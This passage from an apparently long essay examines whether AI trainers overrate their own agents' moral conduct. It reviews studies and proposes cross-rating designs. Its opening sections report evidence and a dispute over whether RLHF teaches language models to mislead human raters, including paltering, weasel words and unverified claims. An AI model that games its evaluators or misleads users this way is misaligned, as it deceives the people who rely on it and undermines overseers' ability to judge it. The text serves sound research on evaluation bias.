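But this evidence is weaker than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward model was never given the story that the questions were about, and the model in training was given only a short piece of it, which in about 86–88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. When they used a newer model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the human part of the study. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut off, but they did not rerun that experiment.

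*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their design. They say developers often cut inputs short, and that a reward model without the story imitates real people who have no time to check a long source. The critics answer that the original paper presented the set-up as ordinary practice and did not mention these restrictions, and they seem to be right. The critics accept the general worry, and note that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

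The dispute fits the formula rather well. Without the story, a model could not make its answers much more accurate, so the answers differed mainly in how convincing they were. A reward model without the story could not identify the accurate answers either. Because true quality varied little and the scores contained a lot of error, selection mostly favoured answers that had been scored too highly. When the critics supplied the missing information, selection favoured better answers. How far a trainer builds her own errors into an agent therefore depends on how much of what matters she can see. She can read everything her agent writes to the grieving owner, but she usually cannot see whether the reply comforted him for a week or led him to leave his next dog untreated.

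*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, all four measured kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. The increases were smaller in a test of political neutrality, at about 4 to 10%. Paltering is especially relevant to moral conduct because a trainer who checks only whether each sentence is true will miss it. An agent can tell the owner nothing false about his dog and still leave him believing that nobody could have helped it.

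### When raters want different conduct

The same calculation applies to value agreement, where the trainer's "error" is really a moral conviction. Selection favours whatever raises the score she gives, whether that is an omission she has not noticed or a gentleness she values more than others do.

Value agreement can explain much of a real gap between a trainer's score and other raters' scores only if people differ in what they count as good conduct, not just in how carefully they read. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) tested this with a simulated apple farm. Four agents each owned a quarter of the farm but could pick apples and collect rubbish anywhere on it. Twenty-one people each talked with a system that asked what they meant by respect, then watched the same 50 scenes and labelled whether the main agent was behaving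 respectfully.

The participants agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.336, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement, although the paper's discussion gives 0.23 for the same group. The researchers identified 12 features that people used in their judgements. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed on its own land, while three others considered seven features each. Some cared whether it took other agents' apples, and some excused a trespass if the neighbour had trespassed first. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features.

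Careless labelling would also lower agreement, so to check for this, the researchers trained models to predict the labels. A model trained on 30 of one person's labels predicted that person's other labels with 59% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on all 630 of the group's labels reached only 48%. The difference suggests that people had personal standards that pooling the labels obscured, though 59% is not a strong result.

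People differed less in a second study, in which nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Kappa was 0.460, and the individual models did about as well (79%) as the pooled one (77%). How much a trainer's score reflects agreement with her own values may therefore depend on the situations she tests. Her values can affect the score more when she judges whether an agent is "respectful", a broad word, than when she judges a choice between two outcomes. Both groups were small and came from one university, and the researchers did not train any agents on the participants' standards.

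In *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) tested whether people prefer a model that matches their personality. Each rater spent ten minutes on a personality questionnaire. The researchers used the answers to adjust a Llama model towards that person, and reversed the answers to make a mismatched version. The raters then compared the adjusted models with the original Llama on 300 general prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the matched model 38% of the time, preferred the original 31% of the time, and called it a tie 31% of the time. The matched model did significantly better than the mismatched one.

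The matched model's seven-point lead over the original model is small, and the questionnaire measured traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness, not moral views. But the raters had not built the matched model and could not identify it, so pride in their own work does not explain their preference. A trainer who has spent months correcting an agent has probably fitted it to her own standards more closely than a ten-minute questionnaire could, and she would still like its conduct if its name were hidden from her.

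Her standards may also shift towards the agent's behaviour. Many participants in the apple-farm study began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying off other people's land, and changed it as they saw more scenes and read the system's suggestions. That may have been real moral learning. A trainer's standards could change in the same way as she reads thousands of her agent's replies. If she comes to think that a considerate person would not mention the vet, she will defend an omission that she had previously overlooked.

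## What experiments with people who taught machines have found

People who have taught a machine do not consistently rate it higher than other people do. In some experiments teaching made them feel closer to the machine, while in others it made them trust the machine less or had no measurable effect. The machines were robots, image detectors and apps, and the ratings concerned trust, accuracy or attachment, not moral conduct. There still seems to be no published experiment comparing trainers' moral ratings of their own agents with outsiders' ratings, although one may exist in a neighbouring field under another description.

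### Teaching a robot by hand

Stadler, Weiss and Tscheligi (2014), in *I Trained this robot*, came closest to the missing experiment because they varied whose teaching people believed they were watching. They had 48 people, some of them programmers, teach a behaviour to a humanoid NAO robot by guiding its body with their hands. Each person then loaded a taught behaviour onto the robot and watched it carry the behaviour out. Participants in two groups watched the behaviour they had taught themselves. The researchers told one of these groups the truth and told the other that someone else had taught it. The remaining participants watched a behaviour that someone else had taught, and knew it.

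Comparing the groups who watched their own work under different labels tests for favouritism, because only the label differed. Stadler and colleagues found no differences in trust, but people did see more of themselves in a robot they had taught, which the researchers call self-extension. A trainer might therefore see an agent as partly an extension of herself without trusting it more than an agent someone else trained.

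The trust result is weak evidence, however. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each labelling group had 16 people. A simple comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which would be very large for a change of label. Trust in a robot is also different from a score for how well it behaved. And no participants watched a stranger's work labelled as their own, the fourth condition that a complete design would need.

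Teachers can also be unforgiving. Aliasghari (2021), in *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, tested whether teachers overlook a robot's small mistakes once it has shown improvement. Aliasghari first asked 173 people how serious various food preparation errors were, then used their answers to design an experiment that gave 139 people the experience of teaching robots. The teachers thought better of the robots as they improved. Large errors damaged trust more than small ones, but even a small error could damage it badly, depending partly on the teacher's personality.

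Everyone in that experiment was a teacher, so it can't show whether a stranger who watched the same slip would have lost more trust or less. A mother may be more upset by her son's lie than a neighbour is, and still judge him more kindly. Some participants who count as teachers in this field also did little or no teaching. In a related online experiment, *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers’ perceptions*, 167 participants only had to assume they had taught the robot they were watching, so they had little reason to feel proud of it.

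In a doctoral thesis on robots that people can teach, Tarakli (2026) varied how much people took part in the teaching. Greater involvement made people feel more invested, but whether they viewed the robot favourably depended strongly on its behaviour and transparency. Like the NAO result, this suggests that teaching creates attachment more readily than it raises people's opinion of the robot.

### Correcting a machine's mistakes

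Much of a trainer's work is finding fault with her agent, and that may lower her opinion of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people a system that appeared to draw boxes around human faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and put errors in 18 of the 90 images, either boxing something that was not a face or leaving a face unmarked. All the participants judged whether each image was marked correctly. Some also had to fix the boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections during a 45-second pause between rounds.

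The people who corrected the boxes judged the system less accurate and trusted it less than those who only marked images as right or wrong. Neither effect was large. Correcting the boxes explained roughly 4% of the variation in judged accuracy and 5% in trust.

Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to feel invested in a system that improved under their guidance and to think less of one that did not. For some participants, the system's accuracy rose from 70% in the first round to 90% in the third, and they noticed the improvement. But correcting the system lowered people's ratings of it whether it got better or worse. The researchers suggest that fixing a mistake takes more effort than approving a right answer, so people remember the mistakes more strongly. Participants may also have found the corrections a nuisance.

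The experiment changed two things at once, because the people who fixed boxes also believed they were teaching the system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), by the same researchers, separated the two. Some people fixed boxes with no suggestion that the system would learn from it, while others only marked images right or wrong but were told the system would learn from their marks. Believing that the system was learning made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought it was or how much they trusted it.

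This is the paper's most relevant result on favouritism, because it concerns participants' belief that they had shaped the machine. Still, they may not have held that belief very firmly. When asked whether the system used their feedback correctly, participants who had been told it was learning gave an average answer of 4.71 on a seven-point scale. The whole task took about eleven minutes, which left little time to become proud of the face detector.

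The result for correcting was also weaker than in 2020. In their abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that correcting lowered trust and perceived accuracy where answers were objective, but the effect on either was not significant in the new analysis. Among the people who fixed boxes, only their opinion of how the system had changed over time was significantly worse. The researchers also reused their 2020 data for two of the four groups, so this is not an independent repeat.

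They then ran two experiments on a task that left more room for opinion. A simple text classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, and displayed the five words that had influenced it most. To give people something to correct, the researchers had tampered with it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. One group of participants gave no feedback, a second corrected the classifier's labels and rated the words it displayed, and a third did the same but also replaced those words with their own. The classifier never changed, but the researchers told those who gave feedback that it was updating between rounds.

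| Experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues | People | Effect of more detailed correction on judged accuracy and trust | Perceived trend when accuracy stayed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | 153 | Both lower | Not reported separately |
| Faces, 2026 | 107 | No significant difference (p = 0.050 for accuracy) | Getting worse |
| Textbook passages, online workers | 144 | No significant difference | Getting better |
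| Textbook passages, computing students | 94 | No significant difference | Getting better |

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how objective the feedback was. A photograph either contains a face or it doesn't, so correcting the system just means fixing its mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a passage, so changing the words may feel like fitting the system to their own way of thinking. The participants may also have come to accept the classifier's choice of words, which would explain why they thought it was improving.

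That explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment. The text classifier also differed from the face detector in giving a kind of explanation for its verdicts. The verdicts were objective in both tasks. Every passage clearly belonged to one subject or the other, and only the choice of words was open to opinion.

People who gave no feedback, and who understood that they were only checking the classifier's quality, also imagined that it had improved, so favouritism does not explain the effect. Half an hour or less with the classifier was apparently enough to produce it.

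An earlier study by Parra and Brusilovsky, which Honeycutt and colleagues cite, found what looks more like a favourable bias. People who could adjust the settings of a system that recommended academic papers considered the same recommendations more relevant. Honeycutt and colleagues warn that in research of this kind, people may prefer an adjustable system because their adjustments actually improve it.

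### From faces to moral conduct

Some moral faults are as obvious as a missed face. If an agent tells the grieving owner that it has asked a vet about his dog when it has not, almost everyone will call that a lie. A trainer who has spent weeks correcting such lies may remember them vividly and underrate an agent that has nearly stopped telling them. Reasonable people disagree about the gentle reply that leaves out the vet, as they do about the choice of five words. After a few hundred such replies, the trainer may think the agent is becoming wiser when only her own standard has changed. Agents also tend to give reasons for what they do, as the text classifier did crudely, and a trainer who reads those reasons every day may begin to find them natural.

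If this is right, trainers should be strictest about conduct that independent raters agree on and most lenient about conduct they disagree on. An average over all hundred exchanges could then hide both errors, because a trainer who is a point too harsh on honesty and a point too lenient on tact would look unbiased.

Remembering the faults she corrected won't protect a trainer from selected error. The people who checked faces could easily see the mistakes, and the researchers excluded anyone who misjudged more than a quarter of the faulty images or more than a quarter of the correct ones. A trainer's corrections, however, would leave in place the faults she can't see, and might even make her less likely to suspect them, since an agent with no visible faults can look better than it is.

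These findings also bear on whether a trainer is more honest during training than at the end. The people who fixed faces were at least no more generous than the others during the work, which fits the idea that fault-finding keeps a trainer strict. In the 2020 study, their trust was still lower in the questionnaire after the last round. But they had no release date to meet and no reputation to protect, so their final scores are weak evidence of how a trainer with both would judge her agent at the end.

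### Building a robot and customising an app

Assembling a machine, as distinct from correcting it, seems to increase people's empathy for it. In *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had 40 people build a dog-shaped robot from LEGO parts, which took about 45 minutes. The participants answered twelve questions about their empathy for the robot before and after building it, such as whether they would want to protect it if others took advantage of it. Their average score rose from 34.9 to 38.4 on a scale from 12 to 60. Most of the increase was in scores for imagining the robot's point of view, and emotional concern for it did not change significantly.

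All the participants built a robot, so no comparison group spent the same time with a finished one. They also played with the robot for a few minutes before answering the questions again. Tsumura and Yamada asked the same questions about the other person in the room, and empathy for that person hardly changed, so participants were not just giving higher answers the second time. Participants who built one robot together gained about as much empathy for it as those who each built their own. Colleagues who train an agent together might also share a fondness for it.

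Feeling empathy for a robot is different from judging its behaviour, but Tsumura and Yamada also describe a study by Sun and Sundar that did measure evaluations. People who set up a robot themselves tended to rate both the robot and their interaction with it more highly. A sense of ownership and accomplishment explained part of the increase, while finding the set-up a chore lowered ratings. Tsumura and Yamada describe another study, by Wald and colleagues, in which customising a chatbot had no direct effect on how much people trusted it.

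These findings suggest that ownership matters, but they leave open whether people feel it because they did the work or because the result suits them. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They recruited 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time looking at screens, and gave most of them an app that a language model wrote on the spot. Everyone who used the system answered three questions about their interests and motives, but the researchers gave the model only some people's answers to use in tailoring the app. They also let some people ask for up to three revisions. A comparison group received a standard app instead.

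People whose apps were tailored, but who could not revise them, felt the most ownership, averaging 3.49 out of 5. The average was 3.16 for people who had both tailoring and the chance to revise, 2.88 for those who had neither, and 2.80 for those who could only revise. Tailoring raised ownership by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, while the chance to revise had no detectable effect. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people feel an app is theirs when they recognise themselves in it, whether or not they did any of the work.

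The data do not fully support that conclusion. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers measured eleven outcomes without correcting this result for the number of tests, so it could be due to chance. An earlier study of generated text by Draxler and colleagues found the opposite. Having more influence over the text increased people's sense of ownership, but personalisation alone did not. Revising the app was also clumsy because each request made the model rebuild all of it, which could remove things the person had liked.

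Among those who could revise, people who asked for more changes were less satisfied and felt less ownership. They probably kept asking because the first version had suited them badly. The result may also fit the earlier finding that people value what they have made only if they finish it, since someone who uses up all three revisions and still dislikes the app has worked on it without completing it to her satisfaction. A trainer, by contrast, can usually keep revising until she approves of the result.

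If recognition creates ownership, a trainer might feel attached even to a stranger's agent that happened to act on her principles. Ordinary users could become similarly attached to an agent that a company had tailored to them. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), several respondents felt they had adapted an AI system so distinctively that it had become their own. The researchers ask how those people would feel if they learned that others had used similar methods. Their reactions would be a good test of how much the feeling depends on being the only author.

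### When observers know who designed the machine

A trainer's ratings can also differ from those of independent raters because the independent raters are stricter than usual. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, found that people judged a robot's decision more strictly when they read that engineers had programmed it. The study gave 1,002 adults in the United States a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway mine train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Each participant read about and judged one decision-maker.

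| Whose decision people judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot similarly. Mentioning the engineers reduced approval of the robot's decision by about nine or ten percentage points (p = 0.029 for whether it was permissible and p = 0.008 for whether the robot should do it). Some other comparisons are less certain. For example, fewer people thought the programmed robot should divert the train than thought the repairman should, but that difference could easily be chance.

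None of these people had trained anything, so the experiment concerns only how outsiders rate an agent. Suppose the strangers who gave the agent a 6 had read that a company deliberately trained it to answer that way, and would otherwise have given it a 7. One point of the gap between their rating and the trainer's would then come from the description they read, not from her generosity. The trainer always knows that someone designed the agent, so a fair comparison should at least give the other raters the same information.

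Stricter judgement would not lower every agent's score. Chen and Xie found that judgements shifted towards moral rules, such as the rule against killing one person to save others. People might therefore have approved more of a robot that refused to divert the train when they learned that engineers had programmed it to refuse. In the case of the dead dog, the shift might favour an agent that tells the owner the whole truth over one that spares his feelings.

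Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Some people may object to leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine at all, which would matter less for a conversation about a dog. Others may feel that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and that objection does apply to the trainer's agent. A trainer who rewards the agent for not mentioning the vet chooses that omission for every grieving owner who asks, including those with another sick animal at home, whereas a friend who leaves it out chooses for one man he knows. If she scores the reply with this in mind, she may be stricter than a stranger who reads it as a single act of kindness.

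## How ratings by independent participants detect the bias

When a trainer gives her agent a 9 and strangers give it a 6, she may be generous with all agents, and the strangers may be strict with all agents. Researchers could test this by having several trainers rate one another's agents as well as their own. This design, called cross-rating, measures how generously each trainer rates agents in general and how highly raters in general score each agent, so researchers can separate both from any special treatment a trainer gives her own agent.

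### Four trainers rate four agents

Suppose four people, A to D, each train an agent from the same starting model. Someone who trained none of the agents writes a hundred new situations and records how each agent responds to them. Each trainer reads all four sets of responses in random order, knowing whose agent is whose, and scores each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 without consulting the others. The scores below are invented.

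| Rater | A's agent | B's agent | C's agent | D's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer A | 9 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Trainer B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Trainer C | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Trainer D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The four ratings on the diagonal, which trainers gave to their own agents, average 7. The other twelve average 5. On average, then, these trainers score their own agents two points too high relative to how they score one another's. To see whether this is true of each trainer, the researchers need a model of where a rating comes from:

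rating = grand mean + rater leniency + agent merit + own-agent gap (own agent only) + noise

The grand mean is the average of the twelve ratings of other people's agents. Leniency is how far a trainer tends to score above or below the other raters, and merit is how far an agent tends to score above or below the other agents. Both average zero across the group. Noise is everything else, such as a passing mood or one trainer's dislike of a particular agent's style.

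Apart from the own-agent gap, this is the social relations model, which psychologists developed in the 1980s to study how people see one another. *The Social Relations Model* (Back and Kenny, 2010) explains it with the example of Alan, who thinks Debby is very intelligent. Alan may think most people are very intelligent, most people may think Debby is, or he may see something in her that others don't. Kwan, John and colleagues (2004) extended the model to people's ratings of themselves, which they divided into the person's general view of others, others' general view of the person, and a remainder unique to the self-rating. The own-agent gap is the same remainder, calculated for a trainer's rating of her own agent instead of herself. The arithmetic is the same, but a trainer is not her agent, so findings about self-ratings apply to her only by analogy.

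Loncke, Eichelsheim and colleagues (2018), in *Factor Score Regression With Social Relations Model Components*, give the formulas for a table in which everyone rates everyone else, known as a round robin. For n trainers, with own ratings left out:

leniency = (n − 1)² / [n(n − 2)] × row average + (n − 1) / [n(n − 2)] × column average − (n − 1) / (n − 2) × grand mean

The row average is the average rating the trainer gave to other people's agents, and the column average is the average rating other people gave to hers. With four trainers, her leniency is 9/8 of the row average plus 3/8 of the column average, minus 3/2 of the overall average. Trainer A's row and column averages are both 5.67, so her leniency is 6.375 + 2.125 − 7.5 = 1. The formula for merit is the same with the row and column averages exchanged.

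Other people's scores for A's agent affect the estimate of her leniency because the trainers did not all rate the same agents. A's agent is the best of the four, and she is the only rater who did not score it. The three agents she did rate are slightly worse than average, which makes her look less lenient than she is. Her row average is only 0.67 above the grand mean, and the column term adds the missing third of a point.

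These averages have to exclude trainers' ratings of their own agents, because those ratings contain the gap that the researchers are trying to measure. If A's 9 counted towards her leniency and her agent's merit, part of the gap would look like ordinary generosity or quality. Including every trainer's rating of their own agent would shrink each trainer's gap in this table from 2 points to 1.5.

### Why two simpler comparisons mislead

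Each trainer's expected rating of her own agent is the grand mean plus her leniency and the agent's merit. For A this is 5 + 1 + 1, or 7. She gave 9, so her gap is 2.

| Trainer | Leniency | Merit of own agent | Expected own rating | Actual own rating | Own-agent gap | Own rating minus others' ratings of the agent | Own rating minus trainer's ratings of other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
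| A | +1 | +1 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

All four trainers favour their own agents equally. The most natural check is to subtract others' ratings of a trainer's agent from her own rating of it, but this puts A's bias at 3.33 and C's at 0.67. A is lenient with every agent, which inflates her figure, while C is strict with every agent, which hides most of her bias. A company that used this check to choose its assessors would wrongly prefer C to A.

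The other obvious check compares a trainer's score for her own agent with her scores for other people's. This is fair to C, since her strictness affects all her scores, but it understates D's bias. His agent is the worst of the four and should have scored well below the others. He gave it a 6, slightly more than he gave them, and the check measures only that small difference.

Psychologists long debated the equivalent measures for people, which Kwan and colleagues blame on a failure to notice that the two measure different things. They trace one to Leon Festinger, who held that self-enhancers see themselves more positively than they see others, and the other to Gordon Allport, who held that self-enhancers see themselves more positively than others see them. A later paper by Kwan, John and colleagues, *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, reports four studies comparing both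 measures with the one that removes leniency and merit.

Either simple check gives the right average for the whole group, 2 points, because leniency and merit cancel out. The full model matters when someone wants to know which trainers are biased, or when trainers don't all rate the same agents.

### How much one trainer's gap can show

Unlike the invented ratings, real ratings contain noise. If each rating had random error with a standard deviation of one point, the estimate of a single trainer's gap in a group of four would have a standard error of about 1.35 points. A trainer with a true gap of 2 could then easily appear to have none. The average gap for the group would be much more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.58 points.

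Adding raters improves the estimate of what a trainer should have given her agent, but the rating she did give is still a single noisy number. To learn about one trainer, researchers need her to rate her agent more than once, on fresh exchanges. Repeated ratings also help separate a rater's lasting reaction to an agent from measurement error. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026) note in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses* that a single rating of each target cannot distinguish the two. B may have given D's agent a 4 because something about it always irritates him, or because he was tired.

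Noise also makes raters look more different from one another than they are. In a six-person round robin in Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM*, the estimates of how generously each person rated the others have a variance of 1.77, which falls to 1.31 after a correction for the small number of people each one rated. Likewise, a company that saw widely varying gaps among its trainers might conclude that some were badly biased and others fair, when part of the variation was chance.

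In the model, a trainer's leniency also affects her own agent's score as much as anyone else's. This is not quite true of self-ratings. Kenny (2021) reports a meta-analysis he conducted with Tessa West of 24 studies and 2,992 participants, in which a person's general leniency counted 0.79 times as much in self-ratings as in ratings of others, and the person's standing with other raters counted 0.64 times as much. If the same weights applied to trainers, the gaps in the invented table would be 2.57 for A, 2.00 for B, 1.79 for C and 1.64 for D. The average would still be 2, but the trainers would no longer be equally biased. With enough data, researchers can estimate these weights instead of assuming them.

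A trainer's gap may also depend on which trait she is rating. Kenny examined self-ratings by students who lived in the same university residence. How much they overrated themselves was stable over time, with an average correlation of 0.80 between one round of ratings and the next. The average correlation across different personality traits was only 0.03. He calls this second result quite tentative because the estimates are unstable, but it is still a reason to score honesty, kindness and fairness separately. A trainer who overrates her agent's tact may judge its honesty accurately, and a single score for conduct would not show the difference.

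The gap could shrink as trainers get to know one another's agents. Kenny describes a 2019 study in which people rated themselves clearly more favourably than they rated strangers, but hardly more favourably than they rated people they knew. He also notes that people tend to idealise those close to them. If a trainer has read thousands of her own agent's replies and only a hundred from each of the others, some of her gap may be due to familiarity, which would lead her to favour any agent she knew well.

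### Changing the label on the agent

Cross-rating alone measures the gap in ratings but not how much of it is favouritism. Researchers can measure the favouritism by varying what a trainer believes about who trained the agent.

In the full design, each trainer reads replies from her own agent and from another trainer's. Half of each set carries her name and half carries someone else's, whatever their true origin. She should not see the same reply under both names, so the researchers divide the exchanges at random. Suppose the average scores, again invented, are these:

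| | Labelled as the trainer's own | Labelled as another trainer's |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer's own agent | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Another trainer's agent | 5.8 | 5.0 |

Across each row, replies score 0.8 points higher when labelled with the trainer's name, whichever agent produced them. This difference is favouritism. Down each column, her own agent scores 1.2 points higher than another trainer's, whichever label is used. Favouritism cannot explain that difference, so it must come from selected error, value agreement or both. The two effects add up to the original gap of 2 points.

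The 2014 experiment with the NAO robot had three of these conditions but lacked the one in which people see a stranger's work labelled as their own, so researchers can measure how much the label matters for the trainer's own agent but not whether it would help any agent. If the stranger's agent had scored 5.2 under the trainer's name instead of 5.8, the label would add 0.8 points to her own agent's score but only 0.2 to the stranger's. Perhaps she gives the benefit of the doubt only to replies she already finds reasonable, so that favouritism depends on some shared outlook. In that case, the effects of the causes could not simply be added together.

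The labels have to be believable. A trainer who has spent months with her agent may recognise its turns of phrase, and then a false label will not change her score. Suppose half the trainers see through every false label. The average for their own agents under another's name would rise to 6.6, and the average for strangers' agents under their own name would fall to 5.4. Favouritism would then appear to be 0.4 points instead of 0.8, and the other 0.4 would be attributed to shared errors and values. Researchers should therefore ask trainers afterwards which replies they thought came from their own agents, and must also tell them about the deception.

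Even if the trainer believes the labels, the 0.8-point difference could be a bonus for her own agent or a penalty for other people's. Having her also rate replies with no name on them would help to tell these apart. If her own agent's unnamed replies scored close to 6.2, the difference would be mostly a bonus, and if they scored close to 7.0, it would be mostly a penalty. The result would need some caution, because trainers will guess which agent wrote an unnamed reply.

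### Raters who share the trainer's values

The remaining 1.2 points combine an error with a moral opinion, and changing the labels cannot separate them. The researchers need raters who share the trainer's values but have not trained any agents. Suppose they recruit a dozen people who, like her, think that a newly bereaved man should not be told about the vet unless he insists. These people rate all the agents so that the researchers can correct for their leniency too. If, after that correction, they rate her agent 0.7 points above its merit as judged by ordinary raters, value agreement probably explains about 0.7 of the 1.2 points, and selected error would explain the other 0.5.

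The accuracy of that division depends on how closely the like-minded raters share the trainer's values. If they share them only loosely, they will rate her agent lower than someone who fully agreed with her would, and the researchers will mistake some of her moral conviction for error. The researchers are also likely to mistake error for conviction, because people with the same values often overlook the same things. The 0.7 points may therefore include a blind spot that the raters share with her.

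Researchers can catch shared blind spots by asking everyone to score the replies again after reading a neutral list of what each reply left out. If the trainer lowers her own agent's score more than the other agents' scores, she had probably missed something that matters by her own standards. If she already knew about the omission and approves of it, her score should not change. This test will miss some errors, because a trainer who learns of a fault in her agent may find a reason to excuse it.

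Training an agent can change its trainer's values, so the researchers also have to decide whether to match participants to her values from before or after training. If they choose people who agree with her now, any change in her standards will count as value agreement. If they instead use principles she wrote down before training, the change will be counted in the remainder, along with her errors. Doing both would be sensible, because the difference between the results would show how far her standards had moved towards her agent's behaviour. It would not show whether she had learned something about morality or had just got used to how the agent behaves.

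Like-minded raters should be chosen before they have seen the agent, by their answers to a dozen moral dilemmas. This would identify suitable raters more cleanly than Hegemann and colleagues' questionnaire on perceived shared values. Using the questionnaire would select people who already feel in tune with the agent, which would guarantee high ratings. Questionnaire scores may also reflect plain mistakes. In one validation test, a travel assistant planned a trip to London, Ontario, for a user who wanted to visit London, England, and ignored the user's wish to keep costs down. It scored much lower on acting on the user's values than an assistant that made neither error, but part of that difference may reflect the mistaken city, which has nothing to do with values.

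### How many trainers and raters are needed

The precision of the study depends mostly on the number of trainers. Suppose that noise has a standard deviation of one point and that trainers' true gaps also vary by one point. Nine separate groups of four trainers, 36 people in all, would estimate the average gap to within half a point 95 times in 100. Each trainer would rate four agents, so the study would need 144 ratings. A single round robin of 32 trainers would be about as precise but would need 1,024 ratings, and few people could read the conduct of 32 agents carefully.

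Small groups are less suitable for finer questions, such as how much trainers differ in bias. Nestler and colleagues describe a simulation in which a related method generally worked well, but not when the data came from only a few small groups, such as 15 groups of five. The formulas for leniency and merit also require every trainer to rate every other agent in the group, so a single missing score makes them unusable. In the family study that Loncke and colleagues use as an example, only 362 of the 466 families had complete ratings of how much support each person received from each relative. More complex statistical methods can also use incomplete tables.

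The label experiment works best if each trainer rates under all four conditions, because her leniency then affects all of them equally. If noise is one point and trainers don't really differ in how much the label sways them, 15 trainers would give an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.8 points. Detecting an effect of 0.4 points would take about 52. If each trainer saw only one label, differences in leniency would add to the noise. If leniency also varied by one point, each of the two groups would need about 50 people to detect the 0.8-point effect.

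The number of independent raters each agent needs is harder to determine because it depends on how much the raters agree. Kenny, in *Interpersonal Perception*, puts agreement at about 0.20 when people judge one another at first sight, which means that only about a fifth of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the people being judged. If conduct ratings agreed no better and each agent had its own panel, differences in the agents' conduct would account for 43% of the variation in the average of three raters, 71% with ten raters and 80% with 16. If a company asks three outsiders to check a trainer's score, their average may therefore reflect differences between the outsiders more than the agent's conduct.

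Agreement may be higher for moral conduct when everybody reads the same hundred exchanges, or lower when the exchanges are chosen because they are difficult. The family members in Loncke and colleagues' example knew each other very well, but their ratings still depended more on the rater than on the person rated. Differences between raters explained 19% to 56% of the variation in perceived support, and differences between the people they rated explained 2% to 21%. Relatives have good reason to report support differently, since it passes between two people, but the figures show that raters can disagree even when they have known each other for a long time.

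Having each rater read more exchanges does not replace recruiting more raters, because a rater who dislikes the agent's manner will dislike it in the additional exchanges too.

### When the other ratings are at fault

A trainer's rating can differ from everybody else's because the others are wrong. Trainers who rate one another's agents are especially open to suspicion, since they may be competing for a bonus or a release. If all four trainers in the first table had judged their own agents accurately and marked each rival down by two points, the table would look the same. Every trainer would still have a gap of 2, but the dishonest scores would be the twelve they gave their rivals.

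Independent participants, who trained none of the agents, can help show whether trainers overrate their own agents or underrate their rivals'. Their scores cannot be compared directly with the trainers' because the two groups may use the scale differently. A better check is to have both groups also rate neutral agents made by people outside the competition. Suppose trainers give their own agents a 7 and their rivals' a 5, while the independent participants score the neutral agents about the same as the trainers' agents. Trainers who give the neutral agents a 5 are probably overrating their own, while those who give them a 7 are probably underrating their rivals'. Slaughter and Greguras made a similar comparison in their hiring experiment by including a salesperson whom the rater had neither chosen nor rejected.

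Colleagues may instead go easy on one another. If each of the four trainers added 1.5 points to the other agents' scores, the measured gap would fall from 2 points to 0.5, although every trainer would still be overrating her own agent by 2. Researchers can detect generosity between particular pairs, such as B and D, because each will score the other's agent higher than leniency and merit predict. The social relations model includes a term for this kind of exchange. But if all the trainers are equally generous to one another, the generosity becomes part of the grand mean, and only raters from outside the group can reveal it.

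Back and Kenny describe a block design that may be useful here, in which people are split into two groups and each person rates only members of the other group. Trainers from two companies could rate each other's agents this way, and rate their own agents separately. This removes favours among close colleagues but invites rivalry between the companies. Language models can also fill in the same kind of table by scoring one another's outputs, though they can be related too.

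The ratings cannot reveal a blind spot that all the raters share, because the statistical model includes it in the grand mean or in the agent's merit. The trainers' common starting point makes a shared blind spot more likely. If all four started from a base model that already tended to comfort people by leaving things out, they may all have stopped noticing the omissions.
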